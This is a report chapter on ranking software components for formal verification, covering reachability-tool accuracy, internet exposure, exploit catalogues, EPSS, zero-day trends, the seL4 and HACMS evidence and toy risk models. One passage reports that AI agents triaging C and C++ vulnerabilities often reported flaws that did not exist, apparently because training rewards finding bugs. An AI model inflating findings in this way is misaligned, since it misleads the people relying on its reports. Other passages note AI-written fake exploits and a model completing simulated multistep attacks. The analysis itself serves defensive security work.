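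- *From Noise to Signal* covers 34 million versions of JavaScript packages. The vulnerable code was unreachable in 68% of the cases where a package appeared to be affected.
- Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, checked 113 alerts in 16 projects by hand and confirmed nine. Their automated analysis of 12 Go projects found 31 of 121 alerts reachable.
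- Shi, Tsien and colleagues (2026), in *VEX-Bench*, had experts label 75 alerts in popular Go, Java and Python projects. The vulnerability affected the project in 22 cases, or 29%. In 38 others the code was unreachable.

The Java figure is so low partly because many of the packages depend on the vulnerable library only through a long chain of other packages, and the vulnerable code is reachable only if calls connect every package in that chain. For an application's own alerts, it is safer to expect that between two-thirds and nine-tenths will be ruled out as unreachable.

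These studies don't show that an entire library is out of an attacker's reach. An application that never calls the one function with a known flaw may still pass attacker-controlled data to many other functions in the same library. The studies count alerts that a team can postpone, but choosing what to verify requires knowing whether a component handles any attacker-controlled data.

### How often the tools are wrong

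Reachability tools keep many alerts that they should discard. Shi and colleagues labelled 30 Go cases, of which seven were real. Google's OSV-Scanner flagged 29 of the 30 when it only matched versions. With reachability analysis on, it still flagged 15 cases that were not real, and it missed one of the seven that were. The Go project's own tool, govulncheck, found only two of the seven, partly because 11 of the projects failed to build.

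A wrong "unreachable" verdict is more dangerous than a wrong "reachable" one, because nobody looks at the code again. *When Static Reachability Says No* (Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski, 2026) tested such verdicts by running the programs. In asciinema, a terminal session recorder, 123 functions looked unreachable in a call graph from the analysis tool Joern, but 113 of them ran. In a second program, 19 of 24 did. The paper used programs for which Joern already disagreed with a hand-drawn call graph, so these rates are not typical of Python. In studies the paper reviews, call graphs for 31 Java programs captured a median of 88% of what ran, while Android tools missed 61% of the methods that ran.

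The cause in asciinema was dynamic calls. The program stores the class for each command, such as "record" or "play", as a value, and later calls whatever the value holds. Joern did not link that call to the classes, so it missed everything below the call. Restoring four missing links made 50 of the 113 functions reachable. Plug-ins cause a similar problem because the framework that loads them makes the calls. In oauthenticator, a login plug-in, the tool marked a vulnerable class as unreachable because only the framework calls its methods.

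A call graph can also miss calls that cross from one language to another. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (2026) describes a graph that continues from Python code into the C libraries bundled with it, and identifies 39 Python packages that can reach a vulnerable C function.

Configuration, as well as code, can determine whether an attacker can reach a flaw. The database MongoDB 8.2.6 includes a vulnerable version of the compression library Brotli. As Barsch and colleagues explain, MongoDB's default settings allow only three other compression methods for network messages, so the flaw does not affect a default installation. Many call graphs would still show the library as reachable. An analyst who rules out the flaw for this reason has to record the setting, because an administrator may change it.

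AI agents can read configuration files and reason about plug-ins, so they are a natural substitute for an analyst. On the 75 expert-labelled cases, GPT-5.5 missed 27% of the real vulnerabilities and Claude Opus 4.6 missed 12%. Each case cost about a dollar or less, and took an expert half an hour. C and C++ cases seem to be harder. On 54 of them, Barsch and colleagues found that single agents scored between 56% and 67% when each kind of case counted equally. The agents often reported problems in libraries that had no known vulnerability, probably because their training rewards finding bugs. When four other agents checked the evidence behind each claim, the best score rose to 82%.

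A third verdict, "unknown", helps keep weak evidence from being mistaken for proof. The commercial tool Semgrep uses it heavily. In one module of the data-processing system Flink, it classed seven vulnerabilities as reachable and left 24 undetermined, according to *FIKA* (2026). Another option is to grade code by its distance from the inputs. *Beyond the Attack Surface* applies PageRank to the call graph, giving a function a higher score the more often a simulated attacker reaches it while wandering inwards from the attack surface. Moving a component down the list because it is far from any input is easier to undo than removing it.

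### One image library in two programs

Suppose a mail server makes thumbnails of attachments with an image library that can decode JPEG, PNG and TIFF files. Anyone on the internet can send the server a message. The function that receives the message passes it to a second function, which separates the attachments and passes each image to the library. The library uses the image's width and height, which come straight from the attacker's file, to decide how much memory to reserve. No user has to open the message, so an attacker would need only a flaw in this code.

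The server makes thumbnails only for files whose names end in .jpg or .png, but an attacker can still reach the TIFF decoder by renaming a TIFF file photo.jpg. This works because the server calls the library's general decoding function, which ignores the name and identifies the format from the first few bytes. The analyst has to keep all three decoders on the list unless the server's developers remove TIFF from the attack surface by calling the JPEG and PNG decoders directly, which they can do in an afternoon.

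Suppose a museum uses the same library in an offline tool that watermarks photographs from its own cameras. No outsider supplies any of the files, so the component belongs near the bottom of the list, even though the call graph from the tool to the decoders looks almost the same and a scanner would raise the same alerts. If the museum starts accepting photographs from visitors, the same code becomes a higher priority because the files are now untrusted input.

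The mail-server weights would understate this difference. If the thumbnail code runs under an account like Cyrus's, each entry point scores 4/1 = 4. In the offline tool, where the code runs with an ordinary user's rights and only that user can reach it, each would score 3/3 = 1. That fourfold gap is much too small, because one program accepts files from anyone in the world and the other only from a few members of staff.

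### Counting exposed installations

The number of exposed copies of a program matters as much as whether any copy is exposed, and internet-wide scanning can estimate that number. A scanner tries a given port on nearly all of the 4.3 billion addresses in IPv4, the older version of the internet protocol, records which ones answer, and identifies the protocol or product from the reply. Companies such as Shodan and Censys do this continuously and sell the results.

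In the example, a scan might find 200,000 copies of the mail server. If a survey of administrators shows that 60% of those servers have thumbnails switched on, anyone who can send an email can reach about 120,000 copies of the decoder. The offline tool may have more users, but a scan would not find any of them.

Counts of exposed servers can overstate or understate what an attacker can reach. A flaw disclosed in 2026 lets strangers run commands on NGINX web servers through a crafted session of HTTP/2, a web protocol. The security company Phoenix Security reported it alongside a figure of about 8.8 million internet services that use HTTP/2. That figure can overstate the exposure, since some servers are already patched and a count based on the protocol alone would include other products. An administrator's own records can understate it, because reloading NGINX's settings after an update leaves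 the old program running, so a machine with the patch installed may still be open to attack. Scans also miss services behind firewalls, and the newer IPv6 has too many addresses to scan in full.

### Threat models written by AI

A threat model describes what an attacker might want from a system, where the attacker could get in and what stands in the way. Writing one used to take experts days of reading and interviews. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the company's tool for writing threat models automatically. An AI model maps the codebase, identifies likely targets and uses them to decide which parts to search first. Other copies then scan those parts, and a further step sorts their findings.

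Ordinary reachability analysis can also guide AI bug-hunting. The system in *ATLANTIS* (2025) combines a call graph built from the source code with calls recorded while the program runs, to recover some dynamic calls that source analysis misses. It then drops any reported flaw that can't be reached from a test harness, which is a small program that feeds test inputs to the code. This filter makes sense for fuzzing, but a harness may call functions that no outsider can reach and omit some that outsiders can.

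An AI-written threat model is a good first draft of the exposure column in a list of critical software, if someone who runs the system corrects it. Like a call graph, it can miss an entry point, and scanners will then spend little time there. Its severity ratings also need checking. Reviewers examined 1,752 reported flaws in open-source projects that Anthropic's model had rated high or critical, and found that 91% were real but only 62% deserved the rating. Those figures cover the whole process, so they do not show how much the threat model contributed.

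### Attackers who are already inside

These measurements can give false comfort, because code that an analyst ruled out as unreachable can become reachable after the first breach. Attackers chain flaws together, and many begin with a stolen password or an infected laptop. An attacker who takes over the mail server through its image decoder can then reach the company's internal directory and backup system. They can also reach the offline watermark tool if they can put a file in the folder it reads.

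This objection gets stronger as AI makes exploitation easier. Suppose a target lies four steps inside a network, and an attacker has a 50% chance of completing each step. The chance of reaching the target is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If AI raises the chance for each step to 90%, the chance of reaching the target rises to 0.9⁴, or about 66%. For a component one step away, the chance rises only from 50% to 90%. Current models can already chain steps together. According to Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks from beginning to end.

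Some components may be more exposed than others, because an intruder needs a path to each one from wherever the last step of the attack ended. Analysts can search for these paths too, and they should measure exposure from several starting points. A reasonable set is a stranger on the internet, a customer with an ordinary login, an employee's infected laptop and a compromised program on the same machine.

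Changing the attacker's assumed starting point can reverse a comparison. Suppose the attacker already has an ordinary user's login on each of the two mail servers. Access that counted as 3 units of effort now counts as 1, and Courier's functions that run with only that user's rights count as zero because they give the attacker almost nothing new. Courier then scores 280 + 155 = 435 and Cyrus scores 160 + 140 + 140 + 37 = 477, so Courier is slightly safer against its own users, although Cyrus was safer against strangers.

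The ranking rule uses the chance that an attacker gets to a starting point, multiplied by the chance of exploiting the component from there. For example, if strangers have a 20% chance of exploiting the mail server's decoder over five years, and intruders have a 12.5% chance of getting into the company's network by other means, the chance that somebody gets inside is 1 − 0.8 × 0.875, or 30%. If half of all intruders would manage to exploit an administration console that only the internal network can reach, the console has a 15% chance of exploitation, although it would score zero if only direct attacks from the internet were counted.

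The console's risk depends partly on the decoder's. If a proof removed the decoder's risk entirely, the chance of an intruder getting inside would fall to 12.5% and the console's risk to about 6%. Securing an exposed component therefore also lowers the risk to the components behind it, so the exposure figures need recalculating each time a component is secured.

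## Correcting the ranking with records of real attacks

Exposure figures estimate what attackers could do, so checking them against records of what attackers chose to do can reveal mistakes in a ranking, such as placing a component near the bottom when criminals have already exploited it three times. But these records have large gaps, and AI may be making them less reliable for predicting the next target.

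### The catalogue of exploited flaws

The best-known record is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which CISA opened in November 2021. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* gives three conditions for an entry:

- The flaw has a CVE number.
- There is reliable evidence that somebody ran malicious code against it without the system owner's permission. Failed attempts count, as do attacks on honeypots, which are decoy machines that defenders set up to attract attackers. Scanning for vulnerable machines does not count, and neither does publishing a demonstration exploit.
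- There is a clear remedy, usually an update from the supplier.

CISA added 187 flaws to its catalogue in 2023, 185 in 2024 and 245 in 2025, according to SecurityWeek (2026). KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counts 324 additions by 27 November 2026, 45% more than in the same part of 2025. Most of the rise came after July, with 152 additions against 72 a year earlier. 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines* counts 1,814 entries in the catalogue by early December, still less than 1% of all published flaws.

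To check a ranking against the catalogue, an analyst can order the components by estimated chance of exploitation, using only what was known at the end of 2025, and then see where the 2026 entries fall. Suppose attackers used flaws in 20 of the 260 components on the merged list. A random order would put about five of the 20 in the top quarter. If the analyst's order puts 14 there, the exposure estimates help predict exploitation, but six would be little better than chance. Each exploited component ranked below the top quarter is worth studying, because the analyst either overlooked a path to it or underrated what attackers would gain.

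The matching takes some effort because CISA names products, while the list consists of smaller components. Windows has 14 of the entries for 2026, and somebody has to read each advisory to find out which part of Windows had the flaw.

### Exploit prediction scores

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates, for each published flaw, the probability that someone will observe an attempt to exploit it in the next 30 days. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* introduces the June 2026 version, which scores more than 318,000 flaws. On a measure of how well a model ranks exploited flaws above the rest, it gets 0.633, compared with 0.514 for the previous version and about 0.025 for random guessing.

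Anyone using the scores has to choose a threshold above which to act. Two figures describe the result:

coverage = exploited flaws above the threshold / all exploited flaws

efficiency = exploited flaws above the threshold / all flaws above the threshold

GCVE's *Known Exploited Vulnerability Catalogs*, which compares several such catalogues, shows how the 1,726 entries in CISA's catalogue scored on EPSS in September 2026. A threshold of 0.1 covers 1,274 of them, or 74%. Raising the threshold to 0.5 cuts coverage to 50%, and lowering it to 0.01 raises coverage to 96%.

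Efficiency depends on the total number of flaws that score above the threshold. If we assume that 20,000 flaws score above 0.1, efficiency is 1,274 / 20,000, or 6.4%. The usual alternative is to act on every flaw rated 7 or higher on CVSS, a ten-point severity scale. That rule selects more than half of all published flaws, or at least 159,000. Even if it caught all 1,726, its efficiency would be at most 1.1%.

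These calculations overstate EPSS's performance in one way, because they use scores from after CISA listed the flaws, and evidence of exploitation raises a score. They also understate its efficiency, because CISA lists only a small part of the exploited flaws that sensors detect. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* reports evidence of exploitation for around 12,000 flaws every month, many times the number of new entries in CISA's catalogue.

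AI has also made published exploit code, one of the signals behind the scores, less reliable. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, reports that fake AI-written exploits now commonly appear after a prominent flaw becomes public, and that many supposed exploit repositories contain no exploit code. The new version of EPSS filters such material better, but nobody has shown how much still gets through.

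The main limitation for choosing what to verify is that undiscovered flaws have no score. It is better to look for a pattern across a component's past flaws. If three of one decoder's last ten flaws scored above 0.1 and none of another's did, attackers probably find flaws in the first decoder easier to use or more rewarding.

### Where zero-days strike

Google publishes a yearly count of zero-days. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, count 90 in 2025, up from 78 in 2024 but below the 100 of 2023. The 2025 total divides as follows:

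| Product type | Zero-days in 2025 | Common kinds of flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operating systems, desktop and mobile | 39 | Memory errors |
| Browsers and other end-user products | 8 | Memory errors |
| Security and networking products | 21 | Missing input checks, incomplete authorisation |
| Other enterprise software | 22 | Injection, unsafe handling of stored objects |

Browsers made up a much larger share in 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues attribute the fall since then to browser makers' protective measures, but add that attackers have also become better at hiding.

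State espionage groups particularly target firewalls and VPN appliances, which let staff into a company's network from outside. Just over half of the zero-days that Google attributed to these groups were in such equipment. It is exposed to the internet, has high privileges and usually cannot run the monitoring software that companies install on laptops. CISA's catalogue shows a similar pattern for 2026, with Cisco's entries rising from 7 to 22.

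Ranking software only by its number of installations would have placed MOVEit and Oracle's E-Business Suite too low. File-transfer tools like MOVEit have far fewer users than Windows, but they hold documents that companies will pay to keep private. In 2023 the extortion group CL0P used a flaw in MOVEit to steal data from thousands of organisations. In 2025 attackers using the same name began exploiting E-Business Suite weeks before a patch existed.

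Other counts use looser definitions. *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (Rosendahl, 2026) counts flaws that entered CISA's catalogue on the day they were published. By the end of September, these made up 29% of the 2026 flaws in the catalogue, two percentage points more than in 2025. This count includes flaws first attacked a few hours after a patch, and it misses zero-days that CISA listed late.

### What a proof of memory safety would have stopped

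Memory errors accounted for roughly 35% of the 90 zero-days in Google's 2025 records. If every affected program had been proven memory-safe, attackers would have had about 30 fewer flaws to exploit.

The benefit could be larger for attacks that need several flaws in a row. One chain against Android phones combined a flaw in Chrome's page-rendering code, a memory error in a graphics library and a flaw in the graphics driver. A proof covering the graphics library would have broken that chain, although the attackers might have found a substitute. Another attack escaped Chrome's sandbox, which is meant to contain a compromised program. It passed special values that Chrome treated as permissions without checking them, and so used Chrome's own logic to reach more privileged programs. A proof of memory safety would probably not have stopped it.

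The common problem in network appliances is injection, where a program treats text from an outsider as a command. Suppose a firewall has a page for testing connections. It takes an address from the user, adds it to the word "ping" and passes the line to the operating system. If an attacker types an address followed by a semicolon and a second command, the firewall runs both commands. This involves no memory error, so the firewall can have this flaw and still satisfy a memory-safety specification. According to the security firm Cyble, this kind of injection was the most common type of flaw among CISA's additions in 2025.

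Proofs can exclude these flaws too, but they need different specifications. For the firewall, one might require that outside text reach the operating system only as a single address, and another that no administrative function run before a successful login. Flaws in the design itself are harder to exclude, because proving that the program follows its design would not remove them.

The ranking rule's "share of risk removed" therefore differs greatly between products. For a proof of memory safety, 70% may be a reasonable estimate if the product is an image decoder written in C. For a VPN appliance's login and administration pages, 20% or less is a safer guess until somebody sorts the supplier's past flaws by type.

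### Attacks that leave no record

A flaw enters these records only if somebody notices an attack, identifies the flaw and reports it. Google's 2025 count includes 14 zero-days in edge devices, the equipment at the boundary of a network. Charrier and colleagues think the true number is higher because defenders can see little of what happens inside these devices. Firmware and industrial controllers are even harder to monitor. Operators may mistake an attack on a pump controller for a worn part. CISA added the first flaw in a server management controller to its catalogue only in June 2025.

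CISA's conditions leave out other attacks. If a cloud provider repairs a flaw in its own service, customers have nothing to install, so the flaw will usually fail the third condition. The catalogue is also meant to direct patching at US federal agencies, so CISA is less likely to pay attention to software that matters mainly elsewhere. VulnCheck (2025) found evidence that attackers had begun exploiting 54 more flaws in September 2025, and about 78% of them were not in CISA's catalogue as of 2 October.

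Combining catalogues helps. GCVE lists 3,135 exploited flaws across all its sources, so CISA's list covers 55% of them. First-hand observation, mostly from honeypots, supports 42% of the combined list, reports support 90%, and both support 32%. The overlap method used earlier for missing components gives a rough total:

estimated total = 3,135 × 0.42 × 0.90 / 0.32 ≈ 3,700

That would leave nearly 600 flaws unrecorded. The real number is probably much larger, because honeypots and human investigators both tend to watch popular products and can miss a spy who attacks one ministry once.

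A long record of attacks on a product can reflect years of attention as much as unusually bad code. A group that has learned how one VPN appliance works will look there for its next flaw, and investigators who caught the group there will look there too.

### Whether AI will change the targets

Attackers compare what a target is worth with what an exploit costs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an extortion gang could earn $300,000 from a flaw in a scheduling system used by 300 clinics and $20 million from one in a popular VPN appliance. If a working exploit for either costs $1 million in expert time, the gang attacks only the VPN. If AI cuts that cost to $50,000, both attacks are profitable. The scheduling system's lack of recorded attacks is then weak evidence that it is safe now, because the record dates from when attacking it would have lost money.

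There is some sign that attackers targeted a wider range of products in 2026, but any shift towards obscure ones has been small. KBY Technologies finds 123 suppliers among the year's additions to CISA's catalogue, up from 92 in the same part of 2025, and concludes that attackers are reaching further down the list of products. But the number of additions also rose by 45%, which would bring in more suppliers even if attackers' habits had not changed. The average number of entries per supplier rose from 2.4 to 2.6. The ten suppliers with the most entries in 2026 accounted for 39% of the total, compared with 41% for the same ten in 2025.

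Data on Microsoft's vulnerabilities are stronger evidence that attackers' choices change slowly. The company issued about 100 vulnerability advisories a month before June 2026, then 975 in September and 1,415 in October, as AI tools searched old code. Dontje (2026) reports in *There's only so much code* that attackers exploited only three of September's 975 vulnerabilities. The number of Microsoft vulnerabilities added to CISA's catalogue barely rose, from 38 to 41. The fully automated attack system that Google reported in November also targeted widely used software, since it started from public patches.

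AI seems to have had more effect on which flaws attackers use than on which products they attack. Of the flaws CISA added in 2026, 71% had 2026 numbers and 13% had numbers from 2023 or earlier, down from 22% in 2025. That fits with attackers quickly turning new patches into exploits. It also means a component's general record is a better guide than a list of its old unpatched flaws.

If attackers moved to obscure code, the records would be slow to show it, because few people monitor that code. The records also cannot show what attackers are preparing. In 2025, according to Charrier and colleagues, spies linked to China broke into technology companies and may have taken source code that would help them find new flaws in proprietary products. A model that can read stolen code cheaply would make that code much more useful to them.

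### Weighting history against exposure

CISA's patching directive of June 2026 already gives great weight to whether a system is exposed to the internet. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out all 16 combinations of the directive's four factors. An agency has three days to fix a flaw on an exposed system if the flaw is easy to exploit automatically and gives an attacker total control, even if nobody has ever exploited it. It has 14 days to fix a flaw that attackers are known to use if the system is not exposed and the attack cannot be automated. According to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), only 1% of cases at one large agency fell into the three-day group, and more than 60% could wait for the next system upgrade.

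Ranking components for verification calls for a similar imbalance. A recorded attack should raise a component's estimated chance of exploitation. A clean record should lower it only if somebody would have noticed an attack and if attackers could already afford one. This formula does both:

rate = (w × x + k) / (w + t × d × r)

- x is the number of exploited flaws per year that the exposure analysis predicts.
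- w is the number of years of complete records that the analyst thinks this prediction is worth.
- k is the number of exploited flaws on record over the past t years.
- d is the share of such flaws that would have reached the records.
- r is the past rate of exploitation divided by the rate expected from now on.

The chance of exploitation over five years is then 1 − exp(−5 × rate). In the table, three components start with the same prediction of 0.045 exploited flaws a year, or a 20% chance over five years. Each has a five-year record, and w is 5. The other values are judgements, except the VPN appliance's 0.7, which is roughly CISA's 2025 additions divided by its 2026 additions.

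| | VPN appliance | Image decoder | Management-controller firmware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exploited flaws on record (k) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Share recorded (d) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Past rate / future rate (r) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Chance from exposure alone | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Chance after using the record | 60% | 15% | 20% |

One recorded flaw triples the VPN appliance's chance. The decoder's clean record lowers its chance by a quarter. The firmware's clean record changes its chance very little, because hardly anyone would have seen an attack on it. An analyst who trusts the exposure estimate less should lower w, which gives the record more influence. If a supplier has rewritten a component, its record should restart from the date of the rewrite, since earlier attacks mostly involved code that no longer exists.

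## Whether to start with the foundations or the most exposed code

The ranking rule scores each component separately, but some components support all the others. A kernel is the core of an operating system, the part that controls the hardware and keeps running programs out of one another's memory. A hypervisor does the same for virtual machines, which are simulated computers sharing one physical machine. Outsiders can rarely send data directly to either, so both tend to rank low on exposure, yet a flaw in one can put everything that runs on it at risk. Specialists disagree about whether to start with these foundations or with the code attackers can reach today.

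### The case for foundations

Gernot Heiser, a co-creator of the verified kernel seL4, argues for starting with the foundations. "A computer system can only be as reliable as its operating system," Heiser (2026) writes in *seL4*. *Microkernels really do improve security* (microkerneldude, 2018), an earlier post on Heiser's blog, states more bluntly that security is "only achievable with a (verified) microkernel design".

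A microkernel keeps only the essentials in the privileged core, about 10,000 lines of code in seL4. Drivers, file systems and network code run outside it as separate programs with few permissions. In Linux they all run inside the kernel, so a flaw in one driver can give an attacker control of the whole machine.

Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018), in *The Jury Is In*, took all 115 Linux flaws rated critical by late 2017 and worked out what each could do if the same functions ran on a microkernel. They judged that 96% would no longer be critical, and that a verified microkernel would eliminate 40% completely, compared with 29% for an unverified one. Most of the benefit therefore came from splitting up the system, with the proof adding 11 percentage points to the share eliminated. The study assumed that the application on top had no bugs, which is a large assumption for most software.

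Proofs about other programs also need a sound kernel. A proof that a parser never writes outside its own memory says nothing about an intruder in another program who uses a kernel flaw to change that memory. And a kernel that enforces boundaries lets experts verify each component separately. If proof effort grows with the square of size, dividing a program of n lines into k equal, isolated parts reduces the effort from n² to

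k × (n/k)² = n²/k

Verifying the software in ten parts would therefore take a tenth of the effort of verifying it whole. Heiser calls this estimate highly optimistic because the parts together need a longer specification than the whole.

Reuse is another reason to start with the foundations. Experts have to verify a kernel once, and then anyone can build on it. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (Brugger, Denis and Müller, 2025) analysed interviews with 29 practitioners. Criticality was a key reason to verify something for 22 of them, and eight mentioned wide use. Some also preferred stable, self-contained code, a description that fits kernels and cryptographic libraries better than a web application that changes every day. Most of the practitioners were researchers, though, and many built verification tools.

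### The case for exposed code

Daniel Bernstein, who wrote the mail server qmail, made the best-known argument against relying on containment. In his 2007 essay *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0*, he called the principle of least privilege, the rule that every program should have only the permissions it needs, "fundamentally wrong" (quoted in Schneier on Security's *Thoughts on the Security of qmail*).

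Lecture slides from the University of Minnesota explain one of Bernstein's examples, a helper program that the Netscape browser used to look up the network addresses of websites. Even if the operating system reliably stops the helper from reading the user's files, an attacker who takes it over can still return false addresses, direct the browser to their own machine and read the user's private web data as it passes through.

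Like microkernel designers, Bernstein also wanted to reduce the amount of code that users have to trust. He was not writing about the order of verification. A review of the essay in The Morning Paper (2018) accepts the overall argument but doubts that least privilege brings no security at all. The useful point for ranking is that a kernel can only enforce permissions, so it cannot stop a program from misusing data the program is allowed to read.

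Many real thefts fit this pattern. The gang that exploited MOVEit wanted documents that the software was allowed to read, so a verified kernel would not have stopped the theft. But attackers still target foundations. Operating systems and enterprise products had nearly equal shares of the zero-days in Google's 2025 count.

Starting with the foundations is also a much bigger job than replacing one exposed parser. Nobody can verify Linux at its present size, so most organisations would have to move to a different foundation, which Heiser admits is hard. seL4 comes with no file system, networking or device drivers, and most successful products so far have needed its creators or people they trained. Newer systems built on top of it, such as LionsOS, supply some of the missing parts.

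### The HACMS experiments

The best practical evidence comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017. Its researchers rebuilt software for several vehicles, including a hobby quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly itself. A red team (professional testers hired to attack the vehicles) assessed them at the start and after each of three 18-month phases. According to *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), the testers had full access to the source code and documentation, and six weeks for an assessment.

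At first, the attackers easily took control of the quadcopter in flight and crashed its operator's computer. They compromised the helicopter within an hour through configuration and memory problems in third-party components, as Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018) report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*.

In the first phase, the researchers happened to secure the two aircraft in opposite orders. On the quadcopter, they began with the exposed code. They rewrote much of the flight control and radio communication in Ivory, a language that rules out memory errors, and proved that the aircraft would drop any malformed or unauthenticated message. The quadcopter had a small new operating system but did not yet run seL4. The red team spent six weeks trying to disrupt it by radio and failed.

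Boeing's engineers began with the foundation of the helicopter's software, putting seL4 underneath the existing mission software, which kept running on Linux inside a single virtual machine. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* says that this step adds no security by itself, because all the old code still shares one compartment. But it allowed the engineers to then split the software into separate compartments with narrow channels between them, and rewrite the most critical parts to run without Linux.

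In the finished design, the camera software stayed on ordinary Linux in its own compartment. A component checked who had sent each command from the ground before the command could reach the computer that flew the helicopter. That computer kept VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a proof. The team accepted this because outsiders could reach it only through the mission computer, which ran seL4.

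For the second phase, the red team received root access to the Linux compartment, as if it had already broken in. In six weeks, the team did not escape the compartment or disrupt either aircraft's flight. In one test, it attacked the quadcopter from inside during flight and destroyed the camera application, but the quadcopter kept flying normally. In February 2017, the helicopter flew its course with people aboard while malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer.

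DARPA's case study *HACMS* says that nobody has hacked the system to this day. The red team's final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), credits the researchers with unprecedented security against many important kinds of attack, but records vulnerabilities that remained at the end. One aircraft crossed the boundary it was supposed to stay within because its specification did not match what the designers wanted. Testers could make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because its designers had modelled its braking poorly. Radio weaknesses also remained because DARPA had put much of communications security outside the programme's scope, as it had attacks on hardware.

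HACMS therefore gives each side some support. Rewriting the exposed code was enough to keep remote attackers out of the quadcopter while it carried no untrusted software. Once the researchers added Linux and assumed that an attacker controlled it, they needed seL4 to contain the damage. But they also rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code, so the kernel was only part of the reason it was secure. Few owners of existing systems could rewrite that much.

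### A toy model of the choice

A toy model with invented numbers makes the disagreement easier to see. Ten exposed services run on one shared kernel. Each service independently has a 20% chance of containing a flaw that an attacker can use. The kernel has a 50% chance of containing an escape, a flaw that lets someone who controls one service take over the whole machine. The chance that an attacker gets into at least one service is

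1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89

Full takeover also requires the kernel escape, so the chance of full takeover is 0.89 × 0.5, or about 0.45. Suppose the defenders can either verify the kernel, which cuts the chance of an escape from 0.5 to 0.05, or verify three services, which removes all the flaws in those services.

| | Chance of full takeover | Chance of theft if the data is inside the services |
| --- | --- | --- |
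| No verification | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Kernel verified | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| Three services verified | 0.40 | 0.79 |

If the attacker needs to control the whole machine, verifying the kernel is far better, because even verifying nine services would leave a takeover chance of 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.10. But if the attacker wants data held inside the services, and can get it from any one of them, verifying the kernel doesn't reduce the chance of theft.

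Most owners worry about both theft from a service and a full takeover of the server. If the two options take equal effort, the kernel proof prevents more expected loss unless a theft does more than about three and a half times the extra damage of a full takeover. That could easily be true for a hospital whose patient records are all in one exposed application, but probably not for a factory whose machines stop when an attacker takes over the server.

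### Attackers take the cheapest path

The model also shows why protecting only some of the services can help less than expected. The ten services are alternative ways in, so an attacker who finds three of them closed can try the other seven. Every path to takeover in the model includes the kernel escape, so making that step harder affects them all.

Real attackers have paths that the model leaves out. An attacker who wants to spend as little as possible adds up the cost of the steps on each path and picks the lowest total:

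cost of an attack = the smallest total over all available paths

Suppose breaking into a service costs $40,000, a kernel escape costs $500,000, and tricking an administrator into handing over a login with full control costs $150,000. Breaking in and then escaping the kernel costs $540,000, so the attacker goes after the administrator. If a proof raises the price of a kernel escape to $5 million, the cheapest attack still costs $150,000. If the defenders first make administrator logins harder to steal, so that getting one costs $1 million, the cheapest attack costs $540,000. The kernel proof would then raise that to $1 million.

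The probabilities need the same correction. If there is an independent 30% chance that somebody steals an administrator's login, the kernel proof cuts the chance of takeover from 0.61 to 0.33, instead of from 0.45 to 0.04. That is still a large gain, but a stolen login is then the main risk. Similarly, the HACMS testers found no memory corruption or breach of isolation in the final verified components, but they did find weaknesses in specifications, radio links and the way people used the tools.

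### When each order wins

Foundations should come first where attackers can already run their own code on the machine. Anyone can rent a virtual machine from a cloud provider, so an attacker is certain to get into the first compartment, and the hypervisor is the main barrier between customers. Amazon's cloud business has taken this approach with its Nitro Isolation Engine, a small component that controls all access to virtual machines' memory. The engine became generally available in June 2026, and InfoQ (2026) describes it as the first formally verified isolation of this kind in a major public cloud.

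Saidi writes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the proof covers the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and assumes that the compiler and the hardware work correctly. If a customer installs a badly written web application on such a machine, attackers can steal from that customer as easily as they could without the proof.

Foundations also come first where old software has to stay and a verified base already exists, because the remaining work is mostly ordinary engineering. Boeing's own engineers did most of the work on the helicopter, with some help from the researchers, so the project needed relatively little of the scarcest skill. But a team that would have to prove a new kernel from scratch should compare the benefit with what the same effort, 20 person-years for seL4, could achieve on exposed code.

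Exposed code should come first where one or two programs hold most of what attackers want, or where the owner cannot change the kernel. Both conditions apply to a company that sells file-transfer software for customers to run on their own Linux machines. Verifying the software's login checks and upload code would protect every customer who installs the update, while moving to a verified kernel would require them all to switch operating systems.

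Many specialists now favour combining a thin verified base with verified handling of outside input. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* proposes a library of ready-made verified parts, including input filters and network code, to run on seL4. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* gives parsers and seL4 as its examples of formal methods. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Nora Ammann, a programme director at the British research agency ARIA, lists both network-boundary components and foundational software as targets. Ammann writes of the foundations that "hardening one component protects thousands of systems downstream".

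The same can be true of input handling if many services share it. Suppose that half of the usable flaws in the toy model's ten services come from one input library that they all use. Verifying that library cuts each service's chance of a usable flaw from 20% to 10%, and the chance that an attacker gets into at least one service from 89% to 65%. This reduces the risk more than verifying three whole services would. With the verified kernel underneath, the chance of full takeover falls to 3%. A team with access to a verified base can therefore adopt it and spend its own proof effort on the input code shared by the most services.

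## Choosing between proof, rewriting, sandboxing and replacement

A ranked list shows where the risk is, but there are several ways to treat each component on it, and proof is often not the best one to start with. Treatments differ in the share of risk they remove and the effort they take, so an image decoder can be a high priority for sandboxing but a low priority for proof. Sandboxing means running code with so few permissions that an attacker who takes it over gains little.

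### What each treatment removes and leaves

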